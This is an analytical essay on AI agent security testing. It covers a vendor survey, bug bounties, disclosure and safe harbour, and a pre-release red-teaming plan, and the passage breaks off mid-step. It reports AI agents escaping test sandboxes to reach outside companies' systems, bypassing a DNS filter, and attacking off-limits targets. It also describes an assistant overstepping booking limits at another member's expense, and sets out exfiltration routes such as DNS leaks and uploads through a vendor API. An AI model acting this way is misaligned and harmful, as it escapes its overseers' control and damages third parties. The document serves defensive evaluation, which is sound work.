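System cards come from the few companies that train the largest models. Seeing how ordinary products compare requires examining many of them in the same way. The AI Risk Quadrant, published in June 2026, scored 100 commercial and publicly available agents. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* attributes the survey to independent researchers, but Adversa AI, which published the survey, sells security for agents and benefits if buyers think most agents are badly defended.

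The 11% is not really a pass rate, because it excludes agents with smaller attack surfaces however safe they are. The survey divides agents into four groups according to their attack surface (the ways an attacker can reach them) and the strength of their defences. The 11% have a large attack surface and strong defences, while another 40% have a large attack surface and weak defences. The other 49% have smaller attack surfaces, and one of their two groups apparently consists of agents with strong defences.

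Adversa AI's *Claude Code Agent Security Risks*, one of the profiles behind the survey, shows how the scoring works. It rates ten possible entry points, including memory, configuration files and output. Each gets up to 4 points for its design, and a penalty for known vulnerabilities can raise the score to 5. The profile then rates how much damage a hijacked agent could do, and gives up to 3 points to each of five kinds of defence. Claude Code got 3 out of 15 for defence because Adversa AI scores only the default settings, and users have to turn on Claude Code's sandbox and detailed logging themselves.

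Scoring the defaults is reasonable, since many users never change them. The penalty for known vulnerabilities is harder to justify. Claude Code's output handling got the maximum score of 5, based partly on the DNS leak that Anthropic had fixed in June 2025. Such penalties mostly affect the products that researchers study most. A caveat in the survey covers part of this problem: kinds of agent with few published vulnerabilities may have others that researchers have not yet found.

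Some of the survey's other findings are also weaker than they sound:

- *83% of claimed defences lack independent verification.* Eugene Neelou, who leads the project, told Help Net Security that verification means evidence from public sources, not confidential documents. A defence that a vendor has tested thoroughly in private would therefore count as unverified.
- *The ability to run tools explains 76% of the differences in potential damage.* The damage score includes points for running code, reaching files and using the network, which are things that tools do. Much of this relationship follows from the way the score is built.
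- *Sandboxing reduces the remaining risk by a factor of about 2.6.* The risk here is the survey's own score. The survey did not attack the agents with and without a sandbox to see how often they failed.

The survey's most convincing result, because it needs little judgement, is that 98 of the 100 agents had Simon Willison's lethal trifecta, though the survey counts any outward action as the third part. Almost every agent on the market therefore depends on resisting injections or on controlling what can leave. Computer-use agents, which operate a screen as a person would, scored zero for controls on output. The survey also found that a platform's score could vary widely with its settings, sometimes by more than the gap between whole classes of agent, so a vendor's test of one configuration may be a poor guide to the one a customer runs.

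### Agents that left their test environments

In 2026, some of the vendors' own agents got out of the environments meant to contain them. No outside attacker was involved, but the failures are relevant because customers also rely on isolation.

- In July, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.
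- On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from test environments run by a third party, or while interacting with them, and had gained access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic noticed this itself when it reviewed old records of its tests.
- On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a filter on DNS lookups, the Press Trust of India reported, and OpenAI stopped the run.

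Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that the company began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure. The records already contained the evidence, and Anadolu Agency reported that the affected tests went back to April. The tests had an oracle for whether the model solved its task, but nobody was reliably checking the records to see whether it had stayed inside the environment. Detection was worse in the Hugging Face case, where the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

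The September incident came seven months after OpenAI closed the DNS leak in ChatGPT. The fault was different, because this time there was a filter and the agent got past it. But OpenAI knew about DNS leaks and had tightened its controls after July, and it still had not completely closed the channel in one of its own training environments.

These incidents show that isolation can fail even when specialists expect the agent to attack things. They are poor evidence of how often customers' agents escape, because tests of hacking ability give a model difficult targets and often switch off the safeguards that customers get. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models might tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", citing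 recent incidents involving them.

#### New tests after the breach

In response to the July breach, OpenAI ran a new test that gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and placed two easier, off-limits targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the off-limits targets 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did.

UK AISI got a different result in its own simulation, also published in the Astra card. It gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly.

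A vendor that had run only the first test would have seen a perfect score. The second test also has a weakness, because Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. If Astra attacked only when it believed that nothing was real, 12% is too high an estimate for real conditions. UK AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card. OpenAI also warns that its result of zero covers only two planted services and does not show that Astra would respect every limit.

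Vendors' own tests can miss attack routes that do not involve their models. For example, no test of Claude would have found the vulnerabilities in other companies' software that, according to thezvi, red-teamers used in October to gain access to Anthropic's internal Slack.

### Why public reports can't give a detection rate

The public record can't show what share of an agent's faults the vendor's tests catch before release, because the record consists mostly of faults that testing missed.

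Suppose two agents each have a public record of 20 faults, all reported by outsiders. The first vendor had already found and fixed 180 others before release, so its tests caught 90% of the 200 known faults. The second had found only 5, so its tests caught 20% of 25.

Vendors have good reasons not to publish what they find internally. A fault fixed before release never endangered a customer, and describing it could help someone attack a similar product. Kumari notes that much AI model testing still takes place inside the companies that develop the models. Even faults in released products may get little public notice. Adversa AI reports that for 5.5 months and 130 versions, a malformed hostname could get past the network limits of Claude Code's optional sandbox. Citing SecurityWeek, it says that Anthropic fixed this and another sandbox bypass without a public advisory, so a count of advisories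 would miss both.

Faults that a vendor says it already knew about are also hard to classify. OpenAI said this of the DNS leak in ChatGPT, and counting the leak as an internal find would improve OpenAI's detection rate. But if OpenAI found it after release, its pre-release tests still missed it.

A vendor could settle much of this by keeping a log with one entry for each fault, including those fixed before release. Each entry would need:

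- the dates when the fault entered the product, when that version was released and when someone found the fault
- who found it, and with which test
- its severity, judged by the same rule for internal and outside finds
- what the vendor decided to do, and when any fix reached users.

With such a log, the vendor could calculate the share of known faults caught before release and see which tests caught them. It could use the hours spent on each kind of test to tell whether a low number of finds reflected a safe product or little searching. The vendor would have to wait perhaps a year after release to give outsiders a fair chance to find faults, since the share can only fall as they find more. An independent auditor could publish the totals without the details, which would address most of the concern about helping attackers.

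The log would still leave out faults that nobody has found. A vendor can estimate how many faults a test misses by planting some deliberately. If it secretly adds 20 faults to a copy of its agent and the red team finds 14, the team catches about 70% of faults of that kind. With only 20 planted, the true figure could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, so the exercise would need repeating. It also covers only the kinds of fault that people at the company can think of. If none of them has realized that data could leave through DNS, nobody will plant a DNS leak, and the red team may score well without being tested on one.

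## Outside security researchers: methods, incentives and what happens to their reports

An outside researcher who found a DNS leak in one company's product last year will probably look for one in the next product they test, even if the vendor's testers have never thought of it.

Experience of this kind seems to explain much of the difference between the two groups. In *Hackers vs. Testers* (2018), Daniel Votipka and colleagues interviewed 25 software testers, who look for bugs before release, and white-hat hackers, who are well-intentioned outsiders looking for security faults in other people's software, often for a bounty. Both groups followed similar steps, learning how a program behaved, finding where outside input entered it, and trying inputs that might break it. Their results differed largely because the hackers had seen more kinds of vulnerability, while testers mostly saw faults in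 their own employer's products.

Testers could ask a developer how something was meant to work, whereas hackers had to infer it. Hackers chose their own targets, partly based on the prospect of payment. The study relies on what people said about their work and didn't compare the two groups on the same program, so it can't show how much experience matters compared with time or access to developers.

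Later interviews with AI red-teamers suggest that many have little experience. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did or managed red-teaming of generative AI, and more than half had been doing it for less than a year. They attribute much of what red teams miss to organisational resistance and inertia, and find that some risks to vulnerable users become visible only after release. The study covers harmful content, not network or memory faults, so it is only indirect evidence about agents. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on 22 interviews, some with people who write their own attack data and others with people who reuse existing datasets. Reusing a dataset saves time, but the tests then have the same gaps as the dataset.

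An outsider normally has no source code, server logs or diagram of the system. Claude Code was an exception because it runs on the user's computer, so a researcher could search the program for its list of approved commands. When an attack on a hosted product fails, the outsider may not know whether a filter stopped it or the model happened to ignore it that time. More access would help, as it did when the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards.

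One advantage outside researchers have is time, because nobody expects them to finish before a launch. Zenity's researcher found the reopened Claude sandbox by repeating an old test out of curiosity. Outsiders also don't share the developers' idea of what each part is for. AWS had enabled DNS lookups so that storage would work, and when Unit 42 saw the storage address, it wondered what else the sandbox could look up.

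Outside researchers can also carry an idea from one product to the next. Elad Meged tested the same suspicion about handoffs on three vendors' coding agents, and Johann Rehberger attacked memory in both ChatGPT and Gemini. A vendor's tester could read about such attacks but would rarely have permission to practise them on a competitor's product. However, published reports leave out the outside researchers who searched an agent and found nothing.

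### What vendors will accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, up to August 2025. Of these, 40% ran a bug bounty and another 16% had a formal policy for accepting reports without paying for them. But 36% had no public way to report a vulnerability, and only 18% mentioned AI faults. Among companies that provide models, 48% mentioned AI faults and only 8% had no reporting mechanism.

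The table shows how often the policies accepted or excluded some of the problems they mentioned.

| Problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Getting around authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Extracting the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors agree most about faults defined by their result, such as one customer reading another's data, and disagree about faults defined by what the model did. The counts are also very small. For example, the 71% acceptance rate for prompt injection comes from 14 mentions among 264 vendors. At most of the other companies, someone who finds a prompt injection has to guess whether the company wants a report.

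The largest vendors had more detailed policies, but they drew the line in different places:

| Vendor | Treatment of AI faults, to August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google | A separate reward programme for abuse; no reward for jailbreaks, partly because they affect only the user's own session |
| Microsoft | A separate severity scale for AI faults; frequent changes to the rewards |
| Anthropic | An open request for reports of safety concerns in Claude |
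| Amazon | Coaxing a model into bad content treated as a matter of responsible use, without a clear security impact |

Only 33 of the bounty programmes published what they paid for AI faults. Twenty paid on the same scale as for ordinary faults, nine paid more than they did for most ordinary faults of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI fault than for the worst ordinary fault.

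In March 2026, after this survey, OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty alongside its existing security programme. It now accepts reports of injections in which an attacker's text reliably hijacks a victim's agent, even if the problem does not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* adds that the company's two bounty teams can pass reports to each other. OpenAI closed Rehberger's first memory report in 2024 as a safety issue, but a researcher could now submit a similar report to the new programme.

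According to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the programme covers the Atlas browser, Codex and ChatGPT's connectors, among other products. It pays up to $7,500 for a severe problem that researchers can reproduce consistently, if the report also recommends a remedy. OpenAI pays more for some jailbreaks. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first accepted applicant who found a single prompt that made the model answer five forbidden biology questions. Given the larger reward, a researcher might reasonably have chosen to work on jailbreaks instead of agents that spring.

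Intelligibberish's *OpenAI Launches Safety Bug Bounty for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that a hijack must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. Some threshold is reasonable because reviewers need to reproduce the problem, but 50% is high for a fault that an attacker can try on many people. An injection that works one time in ten would not qualify, yet an attacker who sent it to 22 mailboxes would have about a 90% chance of hijacking at least one agent, if the attempts were independent. If reviewers tried each attack ten times and required five successes, they would also reject about 38% of attacks that work exactly half the time.

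### Paying for one fault at a time

Meged complains that paying bounties per finding encourages vendors to treat related faults as separate, closed issues. It also encourages researchers to split up their reports, because someone who finds five ways through the same weak permission check may earn five rewards by reporting them separately and only one by explaining what they have in common. The vendor can then count five closed reports as progress, although the check is as weak as before.

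The rule on duplicates can have the opposite effect. A bounty programme normally pays only the first person to report a fault, so it must decide whether two reports describe the same fault. If it judges by the underlying cause, as Anthropic did when it ruled the remote shell in Claude's sandbox a duplicate, it avoids paying repeatedly for one repair, but researchers earn nothing for showing that a known fault is worse than the vendor thought. If it judges by the symptom, it pays for more evidence but encourages researchers to split one finding into several reports. I doubt any rule avoids both problems, though a bonus for showing a common cause would reduce the first.

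A good reply to Meged is that bounties still get faults fixed and most of the fixes work. *SoK*, a review of AI and vulnerability research by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at the US standards institute NIST, cites a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% failed to remove the vulnerability completely. Piao and colleagues cite earlier research in which bounties often cost less than a company's own security work. A narrow patch also protects users sooner than a redesign.

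The evidence for design changes is stronger over longer periods. Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 proposed ways to reduce the harm from vulnerabilities and found it strong only for memory-safe programming languages, which rule out a whole class of coding error. As Android's developers adopted such languages, memory errors fell from 76% of the platform's vulnerabilities in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025. After Chrome's developers began to keep different websites in separate processes, reports of one type of bypass fell from nine to two in six months.

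Bounty programs don't pay researchers for proposing a new programming language. A vendor can learn from the reports that many of its faults share a cause, but someone on its staff has to read them together and have the authority to order a redesign. Meged is therefore right about the incentive, but I don't think it follows that vendors should pay less for individual faults.

### Researchers with something to sell

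Bounties pay for only part of this research. BeyondTrust received a $100 gift card for reporting the AgentCore leak, less than a day of the work would cost. The publicity was presumably worth more to the company, as it presumably was to Check Point, Radware, Zenity and most of the other firms whose reports appear above.

A firm that sells protection for agents has a reason to look for alarming faults and describe them in alarming terms. Inventing a fault is much harder, because the vendor can run the attack itself, and in the DNS cases the vendors confirmed the faults. The commercial interest is more of a problem when nobody else can check a firm's claims, such as Radware's 100% success rate over an unstated number of attempts. It is most obvious in the advice at the end of a report, as when Unit 42 recommends a filter that its parent company sells after presenting evidence only that the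 attack works.

Vendors have an interest too. They choose which tests to publish and can describe a fault as a documentation problem. A reader who discounts an outside report because the firm behind it sells security products has reason to question the vendor's reply as well. Without the security firms' marketing budgets, there would probably be far fewer reports, since few independent researchers can afford to spend three months on one agent.

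### When a vendor disputes the report

Piao and colleagues counted the reasons vendors gave in their policies for excluding AI faults. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrated impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said the problem could not be reproduced reliably, four accepted the risk as low, and two said they could not patch the problem.

These answers reflect a disagreement about whether AI faults are special. Some people think they are, because the model learned the failed rule from data and nobody can edit that rule like a line of code. Others think only the result matters, so if a command leaks a customer's data, it makes no difference whether the attacker fooled a database or a language model.

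Vendors can often fairly call a reported behaviour *intended*, because an agent that could do nothing harmful would not be useful. GitHub's policy openly accepts some low risks as a trade-off between security and usability. Calling a behaviour intended is harder to justify when customers could not have known about the trade-off. AWS had a reason to allow lookups from AgentCore's sandbox, but it had promised customers complete isolation.

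A vendor may also say that the problem is the *user's responsibility*. Only the customer knows how sensitive the data is and how much damage the agent could do with it, so the customer has to make some decisions. But customers need to be able to see the risk and easily choose a safe option. Project owners who used the bug-fixing assistant in IBM's tests could not see all the text it acted on. AWS said that nobody should use its starter toolkit's default roles in production, so customers had to replace the defaults to deploy an agent safely.

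The last common answer to a report is that the fault is a matter of *model safety*. One argument for this answer is that a security team can fix an ordinary vulnerability and verify the fix, while reducing injections may require retraining the model, which is another team's job and never quite finished. Google says that fully preventing jailbreaking may be "completely infeasible". I can see why a security team wouldn't want to handle a report that someone talked a chatbot into writing something rude in their own session.

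An injection into an agent is different because the victim is someone other than the attacker and the harness acts on the model's output. Some vendors already accept a report if that output changes a victim's account or data, which seems to me the best of the published rules. It excludes reports of a chatbot being rude but covers payments, deleted files and false memories, so Rehberger's first report would have qualified.

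The demand for demonstrated impact is harder to judge. It keeps vendors from spending their time on harmless oddities, but it also means researchers have to build a complete attack before anyone will act on a weakness. Anthropic set aside the flaw that let Claude Code read any file until Meged found a way to get the contents out. Other researchers might have given up before finding one, and an attacker who found one would have had no reason to tell Anthropic.

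### Silent fixes and missing records

A vendor may accept a report and fix the fault without the public ever hearing of it. The usual public record is a CVE entry. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, explains that an authorised issuer first reserves an identifier and later publishes the record, usually with a fix. Large vendors such as Microsoft and Google are the issuers for their own products, so the company responsible for the fault often decides first whether to create a record. If the vendor doesn't respond, the researcher can go to an independent issuer.

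The CVE system suits software that customers install, because they can use the record to see which version to replace. Claude Code runs on customers' computers, and two of its faults described above have CVE entries. AgentCore runs on Amazon's servers, and its DNS leak had no CVE identifier when BeyondTrust published its findings. Vendors don't always announce faults in installed software, though. Anthropic reportedly fixed two ways out of Claude Code's sandbox without a public advisory.

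If a fault in a hosted product exposed customers' data, customers who are told about it can change their passwords or check what an agent sent out before the fault was fixed. Vendors can defend silence on the grounds that customers have nothing to install and that a description might help attackers. But without a published report, a company that builds a sandbox next year won't know to test for the same leak, and an outsider can't tell whether an old fault has returned.

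### Permission to test

Researchers also need some assurance that the vendor won't punish them. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who reveal flaws. For someone who studies agents, a ban may be a more realistic danger than a lawsuit, since it ends the work at once and takes the vendor little effort.

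In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue over good-faith research and, separately, not to suspend researchers' accounts for it. Their 2025 paper on reporting flaws, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposes standard report forms, broader disclosure programmes, and a way to pass each report to every company it affects. The last proposal is especially relevant to agents because attacks can carry over between models and many products may share one model, so telling one vendor can leave most of the affected users unprotected.

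According to CyberScoop, the US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek criminal charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. But the policy doesn't stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and it isn't clear that "security research" includes getting a model to misbehave.

In January 2026, the bounty platform HackerOne published a safe harbour intended to settle this for AI. Under the terms announced by HackerOne (2026), an organisation that adopts it agrees to:

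- treat good-faith AI research as authorised and take no legal action over it
- grant limited exemptions from terms of service that would forbid the testing
- support the researcher if a third party sues over authorised research.

HackerOne excludes research done for extortion from its general safe harbour, and advises researchers to ask before doing anything borderline.

The AI terms apply only to systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls, which is a serious limit for agents. An attack might start in a Gmail message, pass through one company's agent running on another company's model, and end on a public site such as Hugging Face. The agent's vendor can authorise tests of its own part, but it can't prevent the model's developer from suspending the researcher's account.

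HackerOne's AI terms are optional for its customers. In its announcement, HackerOne names Anthropic as a customer but doesn't say which customers have adopted the terms. Figures from Piao and colleagues, which predate the terms, suggest that protection of any kind was uncommon. Some form of safe harbour appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others. In total, about 54 of the 264 companies, or one in five, offered it.

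Governments have so far paid more attention to audits than to uninvited research. According to the Associated Press, the voluntary White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor may see documents that outside researchers never will, but the accord doesn't give those researchers any right to test the companies' systems uninvited.

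The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes somewhat further. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, and not to retaliate against them for testing or publishing that meets certain conditions. But evaluators have to apply, and the chapter concerns large-scale risks from models, so it might well not cover a leak in one product's harness.

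### More finders and more reports

AI systems have begun to change who finds vulnerabilities. Two papers from November 2026 measure this change for software in general. They rely heavily on CVE records, so they probably miss many faults in hosted agents. The review by Lbath and colleagues has not yet been peer reviewed.

Mosk traced who found the roughly 177,000 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026. Individuals found 52.7%, organisations other than the vendor found 16.5%, and the vendor's own staff are known to have found 3.9%. The remaining 26.9% had no recorded finder. The vendors' share is a minimum, because Mosk counted a fault as an internal find only if a source said so, and a fault that a vendor fixes before release never gets a record.

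In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of large US organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was much better than its predecessors at finding vulnerabilities. Mosk studied 13 of these organisations, including Anthropic. On average, each published about 4 internally found vulnerabilities a month before the launch and 32 a month afterwards. They had already owned the code, so many faults must have survived because searching for them took too much skilled labour. The unquestioned assumptions that Eykholt and colleagues found at IBM are a different explanation, and both may be true.

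The size of the effect depends on the comparison group. Total disclosures by the Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to Chinese firms, which could not use the model, but only about 40% relative to 26 large firms outside China. The second comparison had to stop in May, before the programme expanded.

Outside researchers did not have the model, and many of them moved to other companies' code. Mosk estimates that, relative to researchers who had worked less on the Glasswing firms' products, a researcher who had worked only on them reported 57% fewer vulnerabilities there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Total outside reports to the Glasswing firms still tripled, mostly because of people who had no credit in 2024. If the same thing happens with agents, outsiders will spend more time on the vendors that test least, which is probably where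 they are most useful.

Lbath and colleagues found a similar influx of newcomers. CVE records more than doubled, from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. In 2026, 70% of credits went to people or teams with no earlier credit. Under 3% of records name an AI system as the finder, but most records don't name any tool, so the share found with AI could be much larger.

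#### Reports written by AI

The quality of AI-written reports varies widely. In 2025, about 5% of the reports to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, proved correct, compared with 97% at the encryption library wolfSSL. By 2026, curl's maintainer said the project was receiving many high-quality reports, mostly about faults of low or medium severity. Two bounty programmes have started to require proof with each report, but nobody has measured whether this helps.

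A correct report may still go nowhere. Lbath and colleagues compared how many reports led to a fix in several programmes:

| Programme | How reports reached the owner | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Built into the project's own workflow | 71% within 90 days |
| Google's Big Sleep | Selected reports | 94% |
| Anthropic, after review by a security firm | In bulk | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 5% |
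| XBOW, through HackerOne | In bulk | 12% |

XBOW is an AI agent that hunts for bug bounties. The companies that received its reports judged 72% of the closed ones genuine, so invalid reports can't explain why so few had led to a fix by June 2025. Some reports were probably recent, and the programmes differ in what they target and how severe their findings are, so the table doesn't prove that sending reports in bulk causes the low fix rates. The figures also don't transfer directly to vulnerabilities in AI agents, because many of these reports went to open-source maintainers, who may have far less time than the security staff of OpenAI or Anthropic.

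Vendors that do fix vulnerabilities have not become slower. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to vendors, allows 120 days for a fix. In a sample of 1,417 cases, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time to a fix stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the most recent quarter was 148 days, but that figure covers only six weeks and 28 fixes. Chrome took a median of 36 to 45 days to fix vulnerabilities reported by outsiders in 2026. Mosk also found no slowdown at the Glasswing firms, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%.

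The agent cases range more widely, from one business day for ChatGPT Agent to 226 days for AgentCore. Several took one to three months, which is normal for software. So few published cases can't establish a typical time, especially since researchers are more likely to write about slow vendors.

The larger supply of reports could undermine the custom of keeping a flaw secret until the vendor has fixed it. Vendors commonly get 90 days, on the assumption that nobody else will find the flaw first. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers were trying to exploit it before the agreed secrecy period ended. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they found with a language model as already public.

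So far, the extra disclosures don't appear to have helped attackers, as Rescorla worried in 2004 they might. Mosk found that the number of exploited vulnerabilities at the Glasswing firms did not change, and that a smaller share of them were already under attack when the vendor disclosed them. But those vendors had the better model. If any newcomer can now use a public model to find a fault in a company's agent, the company may not have 90 days to fix it.

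## What red-teaming should cover before an agent is released

If attackers may find a fault within weeks of release, a vendor has more reason to look for it beforehand. The published failures suggest a nine-step test plan. Each step is illustrated with an imaginary assistant that reads and sends email, browses the web, runs code in a sandbox and remembers facts about its user.

### What published guidance covers

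OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released a top-ten list for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) explains that its entries respond to real incidents. The memory poisoning entry, for example, cites an attack on Gemini's memory. The ten headings include memory poisoning and insecure communication between agents but not outbound traffic. A vendor can use the headings to check whether it has forgotten a kind of risk, but it also needs to know which tests to run and which results count as failures.

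LatticeFlow AI's *OWASP / Agentic Top 10* comes closer to a set of tests. The company, which sells AI evaluation tools, reworded the list as 41 controls and linked some of them to automated checks for agents built on Anthropic's managed service. Of the 36 controls for the first nine risks, 18 have a check. The four controls on communication between agents have no checks, and none of the 36 mentions DNS.

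Some of these checks could pass an unsafe agent. One looks for a warning in the agent's standing instructions to distrust outside text, but the model may ignore that warning. Another confirms that the network has an allowlist, but Claude's hosted sandbox leaked data through DNS even though its filter blocked web requests. The memory check has a model scan for malicious instructions, passwords and personal data, so it could miss a false payment limit. For agents in Anthropic's cloud, the check on sandbox isolation relies on Anthropic's guarantees. A customer may have no alternative, but a vendor testing its own product needs other evidence.

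The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a red-teaming guide for agents in 2025 with test procedures for twelve categories of attack, including memory manipulation and the exploitation of trust between agents. Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures, also from 2025, is mainly a catalogue, but it includes a worked example in which an email poisons an assistant's memory. Sotiropoulos and colleagues mention that Microsoft's taxonomy draws on OWASP's earlier work, so agreement between Microsoft and OWASP is not independent confirmation.

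| Guidance | Outbound traffic | Memory writes | Handoffs | What a tester gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's ten headings | No heading | One heading | One heading, on messages between agents | Names of risks |
| LatticeFlow AI's version | Allowlists, with a check | Four controls, one with a check | Four controls on messages, none with a check | Checks of settings and some attacks |
| CAISI's article on the injection contest | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | A case for attackers who adapt |
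| ZwillGen's account of its assessments | Not covered separately | Named as a channel for instructions | Trust between agents | A method, without fixed tests |

Research has similar gaps. Rashidi collected 39 papers on the security of the software and systems that carry out an agent's actions, and only one was mainly about controlling network egress.

### 1. List every input, store, tool and output

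Testers should build the list from the running system as well as from design documents, which can be incomplete. AWS, for example, had enabled DNS lookups that its documentation did not mention. Testers can record every address the assistant's machines contact during a day of ordinary work and ask someone to explain each one. For each item on the list, they then ask whether a stranger could put text into it and whether a stranger could get data out of it.

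| Item | How a stranger's text could enter | How data could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Emails, attachments, invitations | Sent mail, forwarding rules |
| Web browser | Any page it opens | Addresses it opens, forms it submits |
| Chat window | Text the user pastes, pre-filled links | Images that load from outside servers |
| Code sandbox | Files it processes | Network requests, files it creates |
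| Memory | Facts and summaries based on outside content | Later sessions that can send data |
| Name resolution | Text in DNS records | The names it looks up |
| Package mirror | Packages that anyone can publish | Public download counts |
| Vendor's own API | Files or replies from other accounts | Uploads to an attacker's account |
| Logs | Error messages that quote outside text | Anyone who can read the logs |

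The last four infrastructure services are the easiest to forget because no user asks for them. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* notes that coding agents now install packages and use the network on their own. The assistant may do the same when it needs a library to read a spreadsheet. An attacker could publish a set of packages and read their download counts, as Elad Meged did with models on Hugging Face.

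### 2. Turn each promise into a testable statement

Vendors' documentation contains promises such as "complete isolation" that nobody can test until someone defines them. For the assistant, the vendor might rewrite three of its promises like this:

| Promise to users | Testable statement |
|---|---|
| The code sandbox has no internet access | When a program in the sandbox tries every listed route, none of its markers reaches an outside server or appears in an outgoing name lookup |
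| The assistant asks before it sends email | For every message that leaves, a log contains the user's approval of that exact text, recipient and attachment |
| You control what the assistant remembers | The user can see every stored entry, and after the user deletes one, no later session uses it |

If nobody can turn a promise into a statement of this kind, the vendor should remove it from the documentation.

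Each test also needs a result for when the test itself malfunctions. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products that isolate AI-written code. It allowed five verdicts (pass, fail, partial, inconclusive and skipped) and never counted an inconclusive result as a pass. If the server that listens for leaks was offline during the assistant's test, the result is inconclusive, even though no leak was recorded. The vendor should also test the assistant with its default settings, as Andronchik and Lokhmakov did with each product.

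### 3. Assume an attacker controls the model

The simplest way to test this assumption is to replace the model with a script that sends the harness whatever tool calls the testers choose. The result then depends only on how the harness handles those calls, not on whether the model would have followed an injection.

Suppose the assistant can make 12 different tool calls. The testers try each with five kinds of argument, such as an outside recipient or a file in another user's folder, both before and after the assistant has read a stranger's email. The 120 runs take an hour at 30 seconds each. The harness should block each forbidden call or ask the user about it. These tests run without a model, so a warning in the standing instructions can't prevent a forbidden call.

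The script should also try sequences of calls, because ZwillGen reports that an agent may divide a serious action into steps that look ordinary. For example, the assistant could save a file to a shared folder, make the folder public, and then email someone a link to it. If each approval prompt describes only one step, the user may never realise that the file has become public.

An agent can also exceed its authority when no attacker is involved. ZwillGen describes an Australian gym member who asked an AI assistant to book a class. The assistant found a way to book beyond the permitted period, then tried a cancellation function on another member's waiting-list place, which moved its user up one position. The firm tests for this behaviour by blocking the obvious route and watching whether the agent asks for help, stops or tries to get around the block.

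These runs need the real model, and they should include the vague requests that people type. Rashidi cites an experiment in which Claude Code took unrequested actions in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, and in 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement. A tester who always writes careful instructions might therefore never see the problem.

### 4. Watch egress from outside the sandbox

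The outside listening server that catches DNS leaks can also help check the assistant's other routes out of the sandbox. A fixed program in the sandbox tries each listed route with a different marker, so testers can tell which one leaked. They look for the markers on that server and in the records of the DNS resolver, the package mirror and the vendor's API. The program should also try to upload a file to the vendor's API with a second test account's key, which is how Oasis Security got data out of Claude's sandbox.

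Before relying on an empty log, the testers should deliberately open one route and confirm that they can see the marker leave, because the log could be empty either because the sandbox is secure or because the monitor is broken.

Testers who look in only one place can miss a flaw or report one that doesn't exist. In one of the products that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested, the main thread of the isolation software had no filter on its requests to the operating system, but 32 of the other threads did. If they had checked only the main thread, they would have reported that the product had no filter at all.

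The browser needs a different rule because it has to contact outside servers to be useful. For this assistant, the rule might be that after reading private mail, it opens only addresses that the user has typed or approved. A scripted model can test that rule. The test can include choosing among several approved addresses, because ZombieAgent leaked data from ChatGPT that way. If the sequence of page visits can still reveal a secret, the vendor can limit how many pages the assistant opens without asking, which would slow a leak but not stop it.

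### 5. Test memory across sessions

In an article about its entry on memory poisoning, OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), the entry's co-lead describes the central issue as an agent that carries untrusted input forward. Testing for this takes several sessions:

1. **Plant.** The testers copy the assistant's memory, then send it an email with a harmless false fact, such as a new telephone number for the user's accountant. They ask for a summary of the inbox.
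2. **Restart.** They close the session and wait for any automatic summary, then compare all the stores with the copy.
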